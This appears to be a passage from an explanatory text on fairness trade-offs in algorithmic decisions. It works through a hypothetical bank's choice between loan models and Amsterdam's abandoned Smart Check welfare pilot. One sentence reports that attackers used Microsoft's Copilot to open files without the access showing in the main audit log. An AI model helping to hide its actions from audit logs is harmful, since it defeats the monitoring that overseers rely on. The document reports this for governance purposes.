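The limit on the gap can also determine which model is chosen. Only Q qualifies at 5 points, but at 7 points P does too, and it would be chosen because it makes fewer errors. Setting the limit before seeing the results stops the team from picking a number that suits its favourite model, but someone still has to justify the number. Microsoft acknowledged that "it is seldom clear how to make such tradeoffs" and told teams to consult a lawyer.

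### Testing and review

Testing can settle disagreements about facts. Suppose some staff want the scorecard because they think refused applicants would understand it better. The bank could show one group of volunteers refusal letters from the scorecard and another group counterfactual explanations from P, then ask them what the applicant should change. If both groups do equally well, the main argument for the scorecard no longer holds, and P has the advantage of fewer errors and a smaller gap. For systems that inform decisions about people, Microsoft required teams to evaluate whether decision-makers and the people affected could interpret the outputs reasonably well.

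In Raji and colleagues' audit process, auditors also try inputs they expect to make the system fail, then rank the failures by likelihood and severity. The ranking helps a team decide what to fix first, but not how much accuracy to give up for a fix. A failed test may not stop a release. Under Microsoft's rules, a team whose system missed its targets for human oversight or intelligibility had to agree a plan with the reviewers for managing the shortfall until it could be closed.

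Reviewers from outside a team can correct for the team's attachment to its own work. Raji and colleagues recommended an ethics board that includes independent experts and people from marginalised groups, because developers may not notice their own assumptions. Microsoft requires a separate review for "Sensitive Uses", which include systems with a consequential impact on someone's legal status or life opportunities. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts more than 450 such cases from July 2025 to June 2026.

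Internal reviewers still work for the same organisation as the people they review. Raji and colleagues acknowledged this and warned that audits could become a way to manage an organisation's reputation. The bank's reviewers can settle a dispute over P and Q if they have the power to block a launch, but if they can only advise, the bank records their objection and launches anyway.

### Sign-off and documentation

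Suppose the head of lending signs for model P. Signing settles which model the bank will use and who has to answer for it, but not whether the choice was right. The person who signs should be able to delay the launch and pay for repairs, because a junior data scientist who could do neither would be taking the blame for someone else's decision.

Two standard documents then describe the model and its data. A model card, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, sets out how developers built a model, what it is for and how well it works for different groups. A datasheet does something similar for a data set. The datasheet in the photo-booth example showed a fairly even split between women and men, but 78% of the people in the photographs were 45 or younger. Developers who saw this could realise they needed to test the booth on older customers.

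A model card for P would report its 6-point gap, but need not mention that the bank had turned down a model with a 2-point gap. To cover this, Raji and colleagues borrowed the design history file from the medical-device industry. It collects the documents from every stage so that someone can later reconstruct the main decisions. The bank's entry for this choice might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
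|---|---|
| Options | Current model, P, Q and the scorecard, with their error rates and gaps |
| Choice | P |
| Reason | Q would make about five more errors per 1,000 applicants |
| Who bears the cost | Repayers in group B, whose chance of approval stays 6 points below that of repayers in group A |
| Objection | One reviewer preferred Q and would have accepted the extra errors |
| Owner | Head of lending |
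| When to reconsider | After a year, or earlier if group B's approval rate falls by 10 points |

Writing this down does not resolve the reviewer's objection, but a regulator or a new head of lending would know that it existed.

### Monitoring and appeals

Monitoring can settle disputes about predictions. For example, if critics expected P to approve more defaulters, the bank can eventually check how many of its borrowers defaulted. The bank cannot check P's gap in true positive rates, because that also depends on whether refused applicants would have repaid, so the trigger in the table uses approval rates. The trigger also has to allow for chance. If the bank gets 1,000 applications a year, about 50 a quarter come from group B, and an approval rate of 60% among 50 people has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

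Monitoring also depends on complete logs. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Microsoft's Copilot assistant to open files without the access appearing in the main audit log. A second logging system had recorded the activity, so Microsoft could search more than 90 million log entries, and it found no evidence of harm to customers. A bank with only one log could lose the evidence of who overrode its model.

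An appeal can settle an individual case if the person who hears it can look beyond the model's output and reverse the decision. Appeals can also expose a fault in the model. If a bank reverses 12 refusals and nine of them involve foreign credit histories, it can check how the model treats those histories. But refused applicants who never appeal get no benefit until the bank fixes the model.

An appeal can do little about the trade-off itself. If P and Q treat group A's repayers alike, about five repayers in group B would get a loan under Q but not under P. An appeal that checks only whether the bank applied P correctly would fail for all five, because the bank made no mistake. They were refused because of the choice that the head of lending signed, and only a change of model would help them.

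### Five approaches to choosing

In their 2024 comparison, Sanderson and colleagues describe five ways to resolve conflicts like the one between P and Q.

The simplest approach is to pick a dominant aspect, the demand that matters most to the organisation. If that is accuracy, the bank keeps its current model. This takes little effort but ignores how much the organisation gives up on the other demands. Sanderson and colleagues associate it with "ethics washing", where an organisation makes only a minimal effort to address ethical problems.

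Risk reduction starts from an event the organisation wants to prevent. For example, a bank worried about impostors logging in to accounts might collect images of customers' faces. This reduces customers' privacy, so the bank adds security measures to protect the images. The method fits the particular system, but the team may overlook a serious event or misjudge its likelihood, and the safeguards may not make up for the lost privacy.

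In requirements analysis, a team compares possible designs before building any. The team draws a diagram showing which requirements each type of model and data helps or harms. In an illustrative login system, a neural network raises accuracy by 5% over an older kind of model but is harder to explain. Adding face images to voice recordings raises accuracy by 10% but reduces privacy. Of the five approaches, only this one begins at the design stage. The diagrams become hard to use when a system has many parts.

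Weighted ranking gives each option a score from 0 to 1 on each demand, multiplies the scores by weights that add up to 1, and picks the option with the highest total. For the bank, the best of the four models on each demand scores 1 and the worst scores 0.

| Model | Few errors | Small gap | Few inputs | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
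| P | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Q | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Scorecard | 0.13 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.46 |

The scorecard wins with equal weights, but Q wins if the gap counts for half and the other two demands for a quarter each. Sanderson and colleagues warn that such weights can be subjective. The choice of candidates can matter as much. If the bank ignores the number of inputs and gives errors a weight of 52% and the gap 48%, the current model beats Q by 0.52 to 0.48. If the bank then adds S, the model it discarded because P beats it on both measures, Q no longer has the most errors. Q's score for errors rises from 0 to 0.16 and its total to 0.56, so it wins. Because a model that nobody would use can change the result, an auditor should ask which candidates the bank included as well as how it weighted the demands.

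The fifth approach, principlism, comes from medical ethics. Decision-makers first specify what each principle means in the case at hand, then balance the principles where they conflict. Balancing has to meet six conditions.

### Six conditions applied to a refusal letter

Suppose the bank wants to tell refused applicants its main reasons and one change that would have led to approval, but not how many points each input is worth. It fears that people would game the model by opening savings accounts with one euro in them. The trade-off therefore restricts transparency to protect accuracy. Principlism would test it like this:

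1. The bank must have a stronger justification for secrecy than for openness. Gaming is a good reason to hide the points for a savings account, but a poor reason to hide those for missed payments, which are harder to game.
2. Secrecy must have a realistic chance of achieving its purpose. This is doubtful, since a loan broker could still learn the rule from clients' results.
3. There must be no morally preferable alternative. The bank might have one, which is to use the average savings balance over the past year. If that works as well and is harder to fake, the bank does not need to hide the points to prevent gaming. But it would have to collect more data, which creates a new trade-off with privacy.
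4. The bank must restrict transparency as little as possible. If it still wants to keep the exact points from competitors, it can name every input that affected the decision and show the points to whoever hears an appeal.
5. It must minimise the harm from what it withholds. Before sending a letter, it can run the suggested change through the model to confirm that it would have led to approval.
6. It must treat the people affected impartially. The letters should be as accurate for group B as for group A, and as easy to act on.

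The bank's original plan fails the third condition if the new input works. A narrower plan, which withholds the exact points only to protect a trade secret, may meet all six. The conditions help the bank distinguish two reasons for secrecy that it might otherwise have treated as one.

These conditions still leave a lot to judgment. Sanderson and colleagues point out that developers can justify a trade-off by the total benefit or by the benefit to the worst-off, and may reach different answers. For example, the bank's current model refuses 240 people. With a fixed budget, the bank could slightly improve all 240 refusal letters or telephone the 40 applicants who would struggle most to understand theirs. Either plan could meet the conditions, but only if every applicant still gets what the law requires, so a European bank has to meet the standard in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* before it weighs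 the two plans.

### What outside rules demand

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework treats trade-offs as normal, such as those between interpretability and privacy, and advises organisations to resolve them transparently and in a way they can justify. It does not rank the demands, because the right balance depends on the values at stake in each setting. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage, and Microsoft says it aligns its own programme with them. The bank could choose either P or Q and still follow the framework.

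ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for managing AI across an organisation, including assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and impacts, and carrying out internal audits. An outside body can certify that an organisation meets the standard. For a bank, a certificate shows that it has a process for making decisions about AI, but not that its loan model treats customers fairly.

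The EU AI Act goes further for high-risk systems such as credit scoring. As adopted in 2024, it requires providers to describe in their technical documentation any trade-offs they made when choosing technical solutions to comply with the Act, and to keep that documentation for ten years. The public has no general right to see it, so an applicant who was refused credit could not learn from it that the bank had rejected Q.

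The Act requires providers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to overreliance and override the output. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers using AI for credit scoring must also assess its effects on fundamental rights before first use, including what they will do if something goes wrong and how people can complain. People affected by some decisions will have the right to an explanation under Article 86.

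These duties do not apply to the loan model until 2 December 2027. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the 2026 amendment postponed them by 16 months but left the obligations on risk management, data governance and human oversight unchanged. The separate duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system has applied since 2 August 2026, so it already covers a bank's chatbot. The European Parliament expects the Act to take full effect in 2028.

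Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendment from the other direction, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes mostly provided extra time. In the meantime, the GDPR gives applicants rights over automated decisions and requires an impact assessment when data processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk.

### Incentives, authority and staffing

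A bank can adopt all these steps and still give the people who carry them out too little time or power. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Rakova and colleagues interviewed practitioners at companies that build or use AI. The practitioners said that their work was mostly a reaction to outside pressure, that accountability was unclear, and that incentives did not reward the effort.

Sanderson and colleagues say that without a formal policy, trade-offs can depend on the knowledge and preferences of whoever is on the team, but that a policy can also make people follow rules too rigidly. Fairness may also reduce profit. If the head of lending's bonus depends on keeping losses low, she has a personal reason to prefer whichever model approves the fewest defaulters. The bank could reduce this pressure by having another executive set the maximum gap, or by making her bonus depend on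 staying within it.

Microsoft's programme shows the resources a large company can commit. The company's president and chief technology officer lead a council that holds quarterly oversight meetings, and staff in each product group help apply the rules. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams worked on the latest version of the Standard, which now also covers AI that the company gets from others. For those systems, teams must record the risk that remains after mitigation and their reason for going ahead. The company also changed its whistleblowing process to cover concerns about AI.

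Besides the Sensitive Use cases, Microsoft handled nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026, or about 48 a week. Employees answer a few factual questions about each product, and software uses the answers to assign the product's requirements. This leaves experts more time for difficult cases, but it works only if employees describe their products accurately. Microsoft says it added quality checks for this reason.

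All of this comes from the company's own account, which breaks the Sensitive Use cases down by technology and type of customer but not by outcome. Readers therefore cannot tell how often reviewers changed or stopped a product. That figure would be better evidence of the reviewers' authority than the number of cases. A bank, for example, could show that its own review mattered by publishing how many models its reviewers had sent back.

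### Who should choose

So far, only the bank's employees have chosen between P and Q, although the applicants bear most of the consequences. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) asked 777 people in the US about such choices. Each considered a decision about a mortgage, a job, a prison sentence or health insurance. For mortgages, 72.5% found a human decision at least somewhat acceptable, compared with 46.2% for an automated one.

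Participants then chose between competing goals. Some weighed fairness against accuracy, two kinds of privacy, and resistance to manipulation by employees. The two kinds of privacy were protection against membership inference and protection against people working out the make-up of the training data, such as the number of women in it. The table shows the share who put fairness first.

| Decision | Over accuracy | Over protection from membership inference | Over hiding the make-up of the data | Over resistance to manipulation |
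|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage | 25% | 40% | 43% | 33% |
| Job | 32% | 76% | 67% | 51% |
| Prison sentence | 20% | 63% | 73% | 40% |
| Health insurance | 22% | 46% | 44% | 45% |

The paper's detailed figures for insurance and membership inference imply 39% instead of 46%, a discrepancy it does not explain.

Bosri and colleagues conclude that preferences depend heavily on context. However, answers differed significantly between types of decision for only two of the eight trade-offs they tested, both between fairness and privacy. Even those differences may come from the information involved rather than the type of decision, because the job question concerned applicants' criminal records and the mortgage question concerned membership of a minority. Some participants thought employers ought to know about criminal records, which may be why so few put privacy first for the job decision.

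The survey gives limited support for the bank's current model, although 75% of people in the mortgage scenario preferred accuracy to fairness. It described bias as favouring one group, with brunettes as the example, and some participants said that favouring a group was better than marginalising one. They might have answered differently about a model that turned down more people from an ethnic minority. The fairest option also came with highly incorrect results, a much more drastic trade-off than the bank's choice between its current model and Q. The survey did not ask about a trade-off that small, or about explanations.

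The bank can still use preferences like these to decide what to investigate. The mortgage results are a reason to offer applicants a human review, and participants explained in their comments what they want from it, such as attention to people whose credit history is short because they are young or recently immigrated. Preferences can also count as evidence under the first of the six conditions, which requires a reason why one demand should outweigh another.

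But a majority's preference cannot justify discrimination. If all 1,000 of the bank's applicants voted, group A would have 800 votes and could keep a model that works better for its own members. Impartiality, the sixth condition, is meant to prevent this. The law should therefore set the minimum, and the named owner should choose above it, with reviewers able to reject the choice. The bank should consult applicants before it sets its thresholds and report each group's answers separately. It should also ask them about the real options, for instance whether they would accept 16 more wrong decisions per 1,000 applicants to cut the gap from 10 points to 2.

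## Amsterdam's trial of a fair and explainable welfare model

Amsterdam's welfare department applied most of these procedures to a real model. Between 2019 and 2023 it developed Smart Check (Slimme Check in Dutch), which flagged welfare applications that seemed to need investigation. The city tested the model for bias, consulted welfare recipients, tried the model on live applications and then abandoned it.

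Three newsrooms investigated the project together and published separately. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* contains the figures and methods. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a reprint from MIT Technology Review, contains the interviews. The third account is Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025).

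The city gave the reporters several versions of the model, but privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records. City staff therefore ran tests written by the reporters on the real data and returned only totals for each group, which the reporters had to trust. Some reruns did not exactly reproduce the city's earlier results, but the differences were too small to change the findings.

### What the city wanted to improve

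A caseworker in Amsterdam reviews every application and can send a suspicious one to investigators, who may request bank statements, summon the applicant or visit her home. An investigation can delay her payments. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city and former fraud investigator, told the reporters that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and less bias than its caseworkers showed. According to Trouw, the aim was to keep people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much welfare has to pay back the excess. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

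Amsterdam also wanted to avoid another scandal. The national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm, and resigned over the affair in 2021.

### A readable model without demographic inputs

The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a kind of generalised additive model that fits a separate curve for each input. This lets a caseworker see how much an applicant's assets or number of registered addresses raised their score. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 inputs, including previous benefits and applications. It flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

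The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins such as postcodes. The city knew that other inputs might still reveal these characteristics. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) warns of this risk.

Readability does not solve this problem. A curve might show that having several addresses raises the score, but not which groups tend to have several addresses. Between 2012 and 2023, a Dutch student-grant agency scored more than 350,000 students with a simple rule-based risk profile. The profile still contributed to indirect discrimination, according to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025). The original auditors used data on students' origins from the national statistics office to examine it, because the rules alone could not show whom they affected.

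### The fairness measure the city chose

Being selected by the model is a burden, unlike being approved for a loan, so the city focused on people the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the model's first version.

| Measure | Formula | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | flagged ÷ everyone in the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
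| False positive share | wrongly flagged ÷ everyone in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | wrongly flagged ÷ everyone who did not merit investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three measures, but flags against Dutch applicants were more often wrong. The city chose the false positive share because it wanted wrongful investigations to fall equally on each group. It rejected the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong, as too focused on the model's efficiency.

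Making the two groups equal on the city's chosen measure would still leave another inequality. The table implies that 47% of the Dutch applicants merited investigation, compared with 60% of the non-Dutch applicants. If the city had cut the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.70%, the groups would have been equal on its measure. But the model would still have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who did not merit investigation, compared with 26% of the Dutch applicants who did not merit it.

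### The first test and the correction

The city ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

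The city also measured its caseworkers' bias, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. Suppose the data contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of whom merited investigation, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whom did. Giving each of the 40 a weight of 1.25 and each of the 60 a weight of 0.83 makes both groups count as about 50 people. Among those who did not merit investigation, the 60 Western applicants get the lower weight and the 40 non-Western applicants the higher one, so these groups also count as about 50 each. Nationality then no longer predicts the outcome in the weighted data, so the model is less likely to use inputs that stand in for it.

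Before the pilot, the correction seemed to work. The false positive share was almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants, and for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In the city's tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

But the developers had corrected only for nationality, and the bias against men remained. The model was already more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents, and the correction widened that gap. The city told the reporters that its bias analysis had not included whether applicants had children.

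The gap in false discovery rates also grew. If the correction had removed only wrong flags, enough to bring the non-Dutch false positive share down to 13.70%, the non-Dutch false discovery rate would have fallen from 33% to 28%, while the Dutch rate stayed at 40%. Lighthouse Reports calls this kind of trade-off mathematically guaranteed. That goes further than the theorems of Chouldechova and of Kleinberg's team, because a more accurate model could still narrow several gaps at once.

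The city had some warning that such corrections were unreliable. A researcher who compared fairness methods at the City of Amsterdam in 2020 found that they "don't always deliver on their promises", as CBS's *Research into fair and explainable algorithms* reports. She concluded that the trade-off between fairness and predictive power depended mainly on the quality of the original data.

### Approval from experts and objections from recipients

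The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. Staff also assessed its effects on privacy and human rights.

The main opposition came from the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups. City staff first presented the model to the council in late 2021, and in March 2022 it advised the city to stop. It argued that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights, and that processing everyone's data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. That would be 48 in 1,600, though the model also looked for serious mistakes.

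Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), the city's own account, describes the council's contribution as valuable. The developers reduced the number of model inputs and removed age, which the council considered discriminatory, but they did not accept its main advice. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would have supported the project under any circumstances, because there was "too much emotion in that group". Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said that recipients had wanted to know whether the model would help or harm them. The council could influence the design but had no power to stop the project.

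Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, raised a different objection in 2023: reweighting by nationality might leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to those in particular neighbourhoods, and such biases would be hard to detect. The pilot's numbers support his concern about detection. Two sexes, four age bands, three nationality categories and three parenting categories make 72 combinations. If 1,600 applicants were spread evenly among them, there would be about 22 in each.

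The elected city council learned about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt officials were informing the council instead of asking it to decide.

### What happened in the pilot

The model assessed nearly 1,600 applications. The pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, or from April to August according to Openresearch.amsterdam. The model could flag applications for investigation but could not reject them. According to *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the national Algorithm Register, one employee checked each flag, a second investigated if necessary, and a third made the decision. Staff also had instructions and training to keep them from relying too heavily on the model. Unlike in the earlier test, a wrong flag could still lead to a real investigation.

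The direction of the bias changed.

| Who or what selected applications | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Sex more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model before the pilot | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The model also flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and about the same share of its flags were justified. If half of all investigations find nothing, every 100 extra investigations mean 50 more people are investigated needlessly.

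Openresearch.amsterdam's account is more favourable, saying that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. The reporters' version is better supported because they published the totals behind it. Neither comparison with caseworkers is very reliable, because the model had replaced their initial screening during the pilot, so their figures probably came from different applicants at an earlier time.

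According to both accounts, the city could not rule out discrimination. It called its bias analysis inconclusive, which is reasonable for a pilot of this size. If half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, the rate for women would be about 22% higher. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in six. If wrong flags were more common, the same percentage difference would be stronger evidence of bias.

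### Why the test results did not carry over

The model probably flagged too many people because of its training data. More than half of the past investigations in that data had ended with the label "investigation worthy", but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on data where half the cases are positive will give scores that are too high for a population where few are. If 7% of applicants merited investigation and the two populations were otherwise alike, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a real chance of about 9%. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags.

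The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The reweighting depended on how nationality and outcomes were related in past investigations, so it could have overcorrected if that relation was weaker among ordinary applicants. The labels may also have contributed. A flag counts as wrong when an investigator decides the case did not merit investigation, and the city acknowledged that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. If investigators were more lenient with Dutch applicants, the model would look biased against those applicants.

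The pilot shows that a model can pass a careful bias test and still produce worrying results a few months later, so an organisation needs to test again on live cases and be prepared to stop. Because both the applicants and the model had changed since the first test, a single pilot cannot separate these causes. It also cannot show how often fairness corrections fail elsewhere.

### Why the city stopped

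De Koning and others on the team wanted about another 12 months to test and improve the model. If the pilot lasted three months, a full year would have brought in roughly four times as many applications. In the example above, a 22% gap between men and women would then have been very unlikely to arise by chance. With more time, the city could therefore have answered the statistical question, but more people would have faced investigation in the meantime.

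In November 2023 de Zwart formally recommended ending the project. He argued that it risked automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown enough benefit to justify the risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be sure it would prevent unintended discrimination. He later told the council that he would have found a biased algorithm very hard to justify. The council accepted his decision on 17 April 2024.

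The tests had detected the first model's bias, the caseworkers' bias and the problems in the pilot, but they could not determine how much certainty the city needed. In October 2023 the local court of audit had advised the city's executive to discuss that question with the council, and the executive agreed to do so in 2024 (Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023)). The city had therefore run the pilot before its politicians agreed on a standard. Groot Wassink applied a very strict standard, which the caseworkers could not have met either.

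The trial's ending is still a good example of accountability in Bovens's sense. A named politician had to justify the project to an elected council that could impose consequences, and he had the power to stop it. Public disclosure worked less well. The Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use but leaves out the pilot's results and still describes the model as treating groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

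The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. IJmker recalled a colleague asking whether the money could have paid for more staff to contact people in person.

### Whether such a system should exist

People who worked on Smart Check disagree about its lesson. Bodaar said the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that stopping it was also a choice, because the city went back to caseworkers whose bias it had measured. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by 2025.

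Van der Vliet agrees that the old process discriminates, and says recipients had always said so. She did not see this as a reason to add a model. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with rising living costs, burdensome paperwork and officials' distrust of recipients. De Zwart thinks it is illegitimate to judge people by data on past behaviour, an objection that would apply even if every group had the same error rate.

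Organisations still disagree about whether governments should use risk-profiling algorithms. Amnesty International wants a ban on this use, and wants agencies to stop now (van Trigt, 2026). Algorithm Audit, a Dutch nonprofit, would allow profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions and without protected characteristics. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher whose work the city used in its handbook, calls the question difficult. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, she says that discrimination is almost impossible to prevent completely and can be established only after it has happened.

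A ban on such models would leave the rest of the enforcement system in place. In October 2026, Dutch media reported on an internal analysis showing that the fraud unit of UWV, a national benefits agency, fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly (Gore-Langton (2026), in *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames*). The agency's board had received the analysis the previous December.

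De Zwart suggested using the technology instead to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Such a model could still be biased, for instance by missing eligible migrants. But a person it wrongly selected would receive an unnecessary offer of help rather than a visit from an investigator.
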